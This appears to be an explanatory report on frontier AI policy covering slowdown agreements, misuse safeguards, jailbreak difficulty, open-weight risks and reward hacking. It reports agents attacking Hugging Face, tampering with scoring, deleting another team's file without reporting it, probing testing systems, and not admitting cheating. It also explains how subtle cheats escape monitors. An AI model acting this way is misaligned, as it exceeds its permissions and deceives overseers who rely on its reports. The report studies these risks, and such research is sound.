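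A promise to slow down doesn't change any of the scores, so each company would still gain by breaking it. Verification can change them, provided that a cheat loses something when inspectors catch it. Suppose A and B agree to slow down only as long as the other does, and inspectors detect secret training with probability $q$. If they catch A, B speeds up again and A gets 1. If they miss it, A gets 4. On average, cheating earns A

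$$4(1-q) + 1 \times q = 4 - 3q,$$

which is less than the 3 it gets from honest slowing if $q$ is more than one third. Even mediocre inspectors would be enough.

But recursive self-improvement could make a secret head start much more valuable, and faster self-improvement would require better verification. If the head start were worth 10 points instead of 4, cheating would earn $10 - 9q$, and inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats.

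Some companies may be more cautious than those in the table. Suppose A is frightened enough of an accident that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to it. A would then rather slow down if B slows down, and keep going only if B keeps going. If A thinks there is a probability $p$ that B will slow down, slowing down earns A $3p$ on average and keeping going earns $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$, so A slows down if $p$ is above one half. Inspectors could help such a company without imposing penalties, just by telling it what B is doing.

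Zuckerberg is in effect arguing that the original scores are wrong. If lawsuits and lost customers lower the score for continuing recklessly by more than 1 point, a company does better by slowing down, whatever its rivals do, and nobody needs an agreement. This is plausible for a product that leaks its users' emails, but much less so for a disaster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, because a company can't pay out more than it has and most of the damage would fall on other people. Muse is also weak evidence for his view, because Meta delayed a product release, whereas the July signatories were worried about the pace of research inside companies.

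### Who would do the checking?

The calculation assumes that inspectors report what they find. Dave Karpf, who has long written about tech executives' manifestos, doubts that embedded evaluators would. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours at Anthropic earn to end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also quotes a critic of METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

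Amodei has partly answered this. He wanted governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his principles for legislation. But until a legislature acts, the evaluators need the company's permission to work there, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to withdraw that permission.

Checking what another country is doing is harder still. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement, led by the US and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They make verification a key part of it because the two countries don't trust each other. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the more modest recommendation that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before anyone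 agrees to a slowdown. Large training runs need huge numbers of chips, which inspectors can count, but a small team with a better algorithm would be much harder to find.

### The antitrust suit

US companies also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. On 18 September, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it came out. They say that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

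The plaintiffs object to an alleged private deal, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. Public statements of support are not a signed contract, and the court will have to decide whether they amount to an agreement.

That question matters because an agreement is the key element of such a case. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little legal risk, according to Lawfare, which covers law and national security. The risk of a joint scheme depends on how much it commits its members to. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have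 dealt with the problem and met agreed safety thresholds.

The promises that carry the least legal risk also do the least to change companies' payoffs. A company that slows purely by its own choice can speed up again whenever it likes, so its rivals can't rely on it. Slowing is worthwhile for A because B's slowing depends on A's, but that kind of commitment could legally count as an agreement.

Amodei anticipated that antitrust law could be an obstacle and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Their positions are closer than they sound, because each company can admit evaluators on its own, while an agreement between companies to limit the speed of AI development would need legal protection. Even a weak lawsuit could delay such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration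 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear.

### How much are the warnings worth as evidence?

How far to trust AI company staff depends on the claim. They work with models that outsiders haven't seen and can watch how quickly AI is taking over their own research. But they also own shares, want to look responsible, and spend their days with colleagues who share their assumptions.

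Outsiders can often check what insiders report about the present. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's tests, so the account doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the July signatories' claims about automated research. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but less clarity about how much it would speed up AI development.

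Knowing what a model can do today gives them only a modest advantage in predicting how a society will cope with its successors. Amodei at least gave a timeframe for his worry about a botnet, and his 6–12 months end between March and September 2027. If nothing happens by then, he could still say that a swarm had the ability and didn't use it.

Critics often say that such warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public".

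Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replies that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he says he suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He may be right about his friends, but sincere people can be wrong, especially when they agree with everyone around them. A warning is more convincing when the person giving it gives something up. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that an Anthropic employee resigned publicly in the week of Amodei's essay, warning of possible doom. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The theory that such warnings are advertising explains neither departure well. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face is a less clear case,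 because Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

The charge that safety rules would protect the leading companies is stronger. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap generics. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block advanced models that fail safety tests, and open-weight developers might struggle to pass because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

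Still, a rule can benefit Anthropic and also be necessary. Fire codes help established builders, but they are also needed to prevent fires. The conflict of interest is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, which is roughly what Karpf wants. He would rather have government agencies hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause than let those companies design their own oversight. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if everyone develops AI as fast as they can.

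Other critics say that talk of rogue superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and another co-author made this objection to the 2023 letter, citing exploited workers, the use of people's data without consent, and synthetic media. The objection also applies to the July statement, because tools for slowing automated research would not help people who have lost their savings to voice-cloning scams.

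The objection is weaker against the September proposals. Amodei's list of risks includes cyberattacks and economic disruption, and the incident reporting and cybersecurity rules that OpenAI asked for would help against ordinary criminals. Present harm has also become harder to distinguish from future harm since July, when agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it.

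## How misuse is prevented, and how well the safeguards hold

Developers use several safeguards against misuse: they filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. Experts now need many hours to find a general way past these safeguards on the best-defended models, but only minutes on others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove most of the protection.

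### Misuse that companies caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. They used Anthropic's Claude models, or tried to, for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. Some ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud users, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Hackers also used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets, according to *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) links cases in Anthropic's report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

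Only one case involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It was illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs against the rules of that other model's owner. Stronger safeguards may explain why there was only one, but Fable was also on sale for only the last part of the period.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Reports like these are good evidence that misuse happens, but they give little evidence of how often. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, and no company can report misuse it didn't notice. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody else may be able to notice the misuse.

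### One request, five layers

The first safeguard is applied months before anyone uses the model. Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns what was in them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Anthropic with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful abilities, the filtered models' accuracy above random guessing fell by a third, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing gets 25% of the answers right and an unfiltered model gets 55%, a filtered model would get 45%.

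Filtering has little effect on ordinary users when the subject is narrow. It is much less suitable for hacking, because breaking into a hospital's network takes mostly the same knowledge as running and defending one. Filtering can also fail after the model's release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information when they received it with the request, for example through a search tool.

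Developers add the next layer by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This stops the criminal if he asks bluntly, but it may not if he splits the job into innocent-looking requests or uses a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. Developers could train the model to refuse anything that resembles hacking, but then it wouldn't help the hospital's own administrator either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes scoring easier but leaves out many of the hard cases, where the same words could come from the criminal or the administrator.

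Classifiers are separate programs, usually AI models, that read the user's input and the model's output and block whatever looks dangerous. An attacker who has fooled the main model still has to fool the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system from Anthropic, in which a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, backs up the first. The researchers ran it for a month on real traffic. It added 3.5% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of requests. No tester found a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all eight target questions.

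Those refusals affect some users more than others. A biologist asked several models to research a technique for removing human material from patients' samples, which makes microbes easier to detect (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and all four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answer 85%. This was a single question, but a researcher who gets such refusals every week has a good reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

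A classifier can also miss content that the model it protects can interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the classifiers to match.

Account monitoring covers a user's whole history instead of one message, so it has the best chance of spotting a criminal who splits a job across several requests. It also reduces privacy, because a person or an automated system has to review people's conversations. Monitoring tends to catch misuse late, when the user may already have most of what he wanted. After a ban, he can try another account or another company.

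Finally, a developer can limit who gets the riskiest abilities, for instance by giving them only to vetted security testers, but these limits are only as precise as the developer's knowledge of its customers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a restricted version of its Mythos model. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. This led to the June order against foreign nationals, which covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans. Access came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

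Restricting a tool also achieves less if outsiders can rebuild it. Some developers withhold details of specialised biology software partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such software from limited public information. AISI expects the agents to get better at this.

### Why three layers may be little better than one

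Suppose a dangerous request has to pass three layers, and each layer misses 10% of such requests. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose half of each layer's misses are shared. Perhaps they are requests in a language that was rare in the training data of all three. Then 5% of dangerous requests pass every layer together. Each layer also misses another 5% of the total for reasons of its own, and a few of those requests slip past all three by chance:

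$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

About 5% get through, 50 times as many as before. A fourth layer that missed 10% for unrelated reasons would cut that to about 0.5%, but one with the same blind spot would barely change it.

The numbers are invented, but shared weaknesses are a realistic worry. A developer may build its classifier from one of its own models, and both could then misread the same requests. Account monitoring and identity checks are more likely to fail for different reasons, because they don't depend on understanding a single message. Separate miss rates for each layer don't show how many requests get past all of them, and measuring that requires attacking the whole system.

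### A million false alarms

A filter that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong in nearly every alarm it raises. Suppose a classifier reads a billion requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

$$100 \times 0.99 = 99 \text{ real alarms},$$

$$999{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ false alarms}.$$

About one alarm in 10,000 is real. At a minute each, a person would need almost 17,000 hours to check them all. The developer could block every flagged request automatically, but that would refuse a million innocent ones. Even at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic measured, a billion requests would lead to 500,000 refusals.

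A second check on the flagged requests helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would then leave 98 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a harmless question about viruses that one classifier flags may well be flagged by the next. The same problem affects account monitoring. Three alarms from one customer would be very suspicious if false alarms fell at random, but a microbiologist might set off three in a morning with harmless questions.

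The problem arises because dangerous requests are so rare. If 100,000 of the billion requests were dangerous, which is more plausible for fraud than for biological weapons, the same classifier would raise 99,000 real alarms and still about a million false ones. Roughly one alarm in eleven would then be real. Classifiers are therefore least efficient against the rarest kinds of misuse, which include the most destructive.

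### How hard the safeguards are to break

AISI works with companies to test their safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The attacks had become harder to find, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the second took over 7 hours and a new attack. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The comparison covers only two systems, and some of the gap arose because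 a known attack happened to work on the first. It shows that a determined developer can make an expert's job much harder, but it doesn't establish a trend across the industry.

AISI stresses that protection is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers, getting past the same model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. More capable models aren't reliably safer. Across the models in one public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

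Newer results support this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything the team tried, which implies a cost above $14,000.

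The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest held in November 2026. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards at least once.

| Test | What it measured | Weakest safeguards | Strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of 2024–25 | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
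| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | $58 (Grok 4.5) | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Share of attempts that succeeded | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) |

Even a model with the strongest results against one team's attacks may still fall to another's. FAR.AI's costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and it found that expertise could increase successful attacks on some models tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody has since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that elicits help with cyberattacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

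Fable 5 shows the difference between a universal jailbreak and a narrow one. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (a working way to attack through such a flaw). Anthropic replied that this exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and it added an improved classifier. The technique can work without being a universal jailbreak, but a criminal who wants to get into one hospital doesn't need a universal one. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

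Attackers can also keep trying. In Gray Swan's benchmark for biological misuse, a single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^n,$$

which is 14% for 5 attempts and 95% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some requests may never work. Still, the calculation shows why the layers need each other. Refusals and classifiers that work 97% of the time are weak protection against someone with unlimited tries, and much better against someone whose account the developer closes after the fifth.

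FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. If every leading model is equally useful for an attack, the $14,000 safeguard adds little protection while the $58 one remains available. The other developers could catch up, since FAR.AI says that known defences exist for every weakness it found and that some companies already use them.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

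The harm from a broken safeguard depends on what the attacker can do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and were told only the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

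The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four people in that group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The models' safety classifiers can't explain this result, because they were turned off.

With nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

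Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

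AISI's findings are more worrying than those of Hong and colleagues. In AISI's research, people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The two sets of findings are compatible, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. AISI also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. But Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. The more motivated people in AISI's study may have both used AI more and worked harder.

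The trial is good evidence that an AI model can score highly on a biology exam without being able to make a beginner competent at virology. This should also hold for later models, because some of the difficulty lay in skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The size of the effect is much less likely to hold, because the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, an obvious area for later models to improve, and the participants weren't skilled at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

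The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or a group with its own laboratory and years to work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Repeating the trial with current models would tell us more than debating the old result, but each trial takes months, and new models come out in the meantime.

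### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards only work while the developer runs the model. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't read their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model, and users can switch off any classifiers that came with it. The model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can easily undo that with further training. Filtering the training data is the only safeguard that has much chance of still working.

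Some open-weight models are released with weak safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

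This matters because the best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *Open-weight models* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. It also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

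AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind the leading closed models, one will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027, and no company will be able to stop its users. The simulated networks that AISI described in July had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended hospital, though many hospitals aren't well defended.

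Restricting closed models is useful even if open ones are only half a year behind, because software companies can use that time to find and fix many of their own flaws with the strongest models before criminals get similar help. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in arguing that there is little point in restricting closed models when open ones are so close behind. But the delay helps only those who use it, and a hospital that takes a year to install a fix gets no benefit from an extra six months.

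### The case for releasing weights anyway

A hospital, for example, can benefit from an open-weight model by running it on its own machines, so that no patient data leaves the building, and adapting it to its own records. The supplier can't change or withdraw the model without warning. AISI lists these benefits along with safety research, some of which requires access to the weights.

In July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter defending open weights, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and puts critical technology in the hands of a few providers, while open weights let a broad community look for vulnerabilities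 and develop safeguards.

Anthropic, which didn't sign, replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It warned that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Both sides have commercial interests here, as they do in the debate over slowing down.

The signatories are right that outsiders can find flaws more easily in a model they can inspect. With ordinary open-source software, finding a flaw usually leads to a fix, which people install because they want to be safe. But fixing a model's safeguards doesn't stop someone who wants to misuse it and keeps the old copy. The case for open release is therefore strongest for models whose worst misuse would be tolerable even without safeguards, and weakest for models that could give a small group the means to cause mass deaths. Models with cyber ability are a hard case between these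 two, because the same model helps both those defending a hospital's systems and those attacking them.

### Safeguards that survive modification

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to work against people who can alter the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier safeguards rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and it proposes filtering the training data as a sturdier alternative. The reasoning is that refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, so an attacker only has to undo that training. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge at all, so that an attacker would have to supply it.

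In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models noticeably worse at predicting how those proteins behave, but left them about as good at predicting how other proteins behave. The effect was larger in larger models. The researchers then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins, which cost only about $80 in computing for the largest models.

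An attacker would still need the right data and the skill to use it, which would stop many people. Dangerous knowledge may also be harder to restore in a language model than in a protein model, since it may be scattered across many subjects. But AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. For specialised biology models like these, filtering that can be undone for $80 is a poor justification.

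Developers can also assume that every safeguard will fail and measure how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability threshold for biological risk. For an open-weight model, this is a better test than counting refusals because it measures the capabilities an attacker could obtain. But the developer runs it once, with the methods available at the time, and attackers can keep improving theirs for as long as copies of the model exist.

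## How an AI could go rogue, and what has been observed

An AI system could go rogue because of a scoring mistake during training. Developers reward something they can measure instead of what they want, and the model learns habits that score well, including some kinds of cheating. The model later gets a job in which those habits can do damage, and nobody stops it in time. Investigators found evidence of all these steps in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the evidence about training is less direct. Nobody has observed the further step to loss of control.

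### How training can reward cheating

The delivery company's agent, which attacked a hospital to speed up its route planning, could have learned this kind of behaviour in training. Its developer would want to reward finishing a job by acceptable means, but software can check whether the job is finished more easily than it can check how. Suppose that in some training runs the agent finishes sooner by taking computing power without permission. Those runs score well, so training makes the behaviour more common. Nobody sees a problem until a customer connects the agent to a network with other people's computers on it.

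A simple calculation shows how good the checking has to be. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for passing an automatic check and 0 for failing it. It solves the task honestly 60% of the time, so honest work earns 0.6 on average. It could also take a shortcut, such as altering the check, which always passes unless somebody notices. If somebody does notice, the agent loses 1. With detection probability $d$, the shortcut earns on average

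$$(1-d) \times 1 + d \times (-1) = 1 - 2d,$$

which is more than 0.6 whenever $d$ is below 20%. A developer who catches one cheat in ten is therefore still training the agent to cheat. The agent doesn't have to work any of this out, because the training software reinforces whatever scored well.

The harder the task, the better the checking has to be. If the agent solves a share $p$ of tasks honestly, the shortcut pays more whenever

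$$d < \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

Catching 5% of cheating attempts is enough to remove the advantage of cheating on a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, but the developer has to catch half of them if the task is impossible.

Punishing cheats can also teach an agent to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose a cheat earns 1 if the developer misses it and −1 if the developer catches it, and the developer catches a clumsy shortcut 90% of the time and a subtle one 5% of the time. The clumsy shortcut earns −0.8 on average and the subtle one 0.9, so training removes the first and strengthens the second. The developer would see fewer cheats even if the agent cheated as often as before.

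When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the July attack, it found real cases in which cheating had been rewarded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Attempts at this more elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. Showing that it did would require comparing the model with a second one trained in the same way but without the rewarded cheating.

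Developers can't simply penalise every shortcut. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* points out that users often want an agent to find a quicker way, which makes it hard to say where cheating starts. Faults in the training software also leave some tasks with no honest solution. In one such task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent took control of more of the computer than it should have, changed the time and earned its reward.

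Cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking (another name for reward gaming), with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

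Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The instructions came close to saying that cheating was fine, so the 33% is probably higher than it would be in a stricter workplace. This matters less for the comparison between 70% and 32%.

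### How often models cheat

Cheating rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan published results for 20 of them in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. InternetUA gives the results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

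| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Chance could explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, which can hide large differences between them. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would have a much less reliable agent than the score suggests.

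AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to hack through a simulated network to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits or against an explicit rule as cheating. An AI monitor read the record of each run, and staff compared its verdicts with cases they had found by hand. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums.

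Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concludes that how developers train a model matters a great deal, as well as how capable it is. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had written out the question of whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead, so ignorance of the rules can't explain those cases, though it may explain others.

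AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The calculation above would lead us to expect this behavior, since an agent can't gain anything by working honestly on an impossible task.

Measuring cheating is hard because a person or program has to decide what counts. CAISI had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software found in old test records, but acknowledges that the software may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into coding tasks so that software can tell for certain when an agent uses one. However, this method catches only the cheats the researchers planted.

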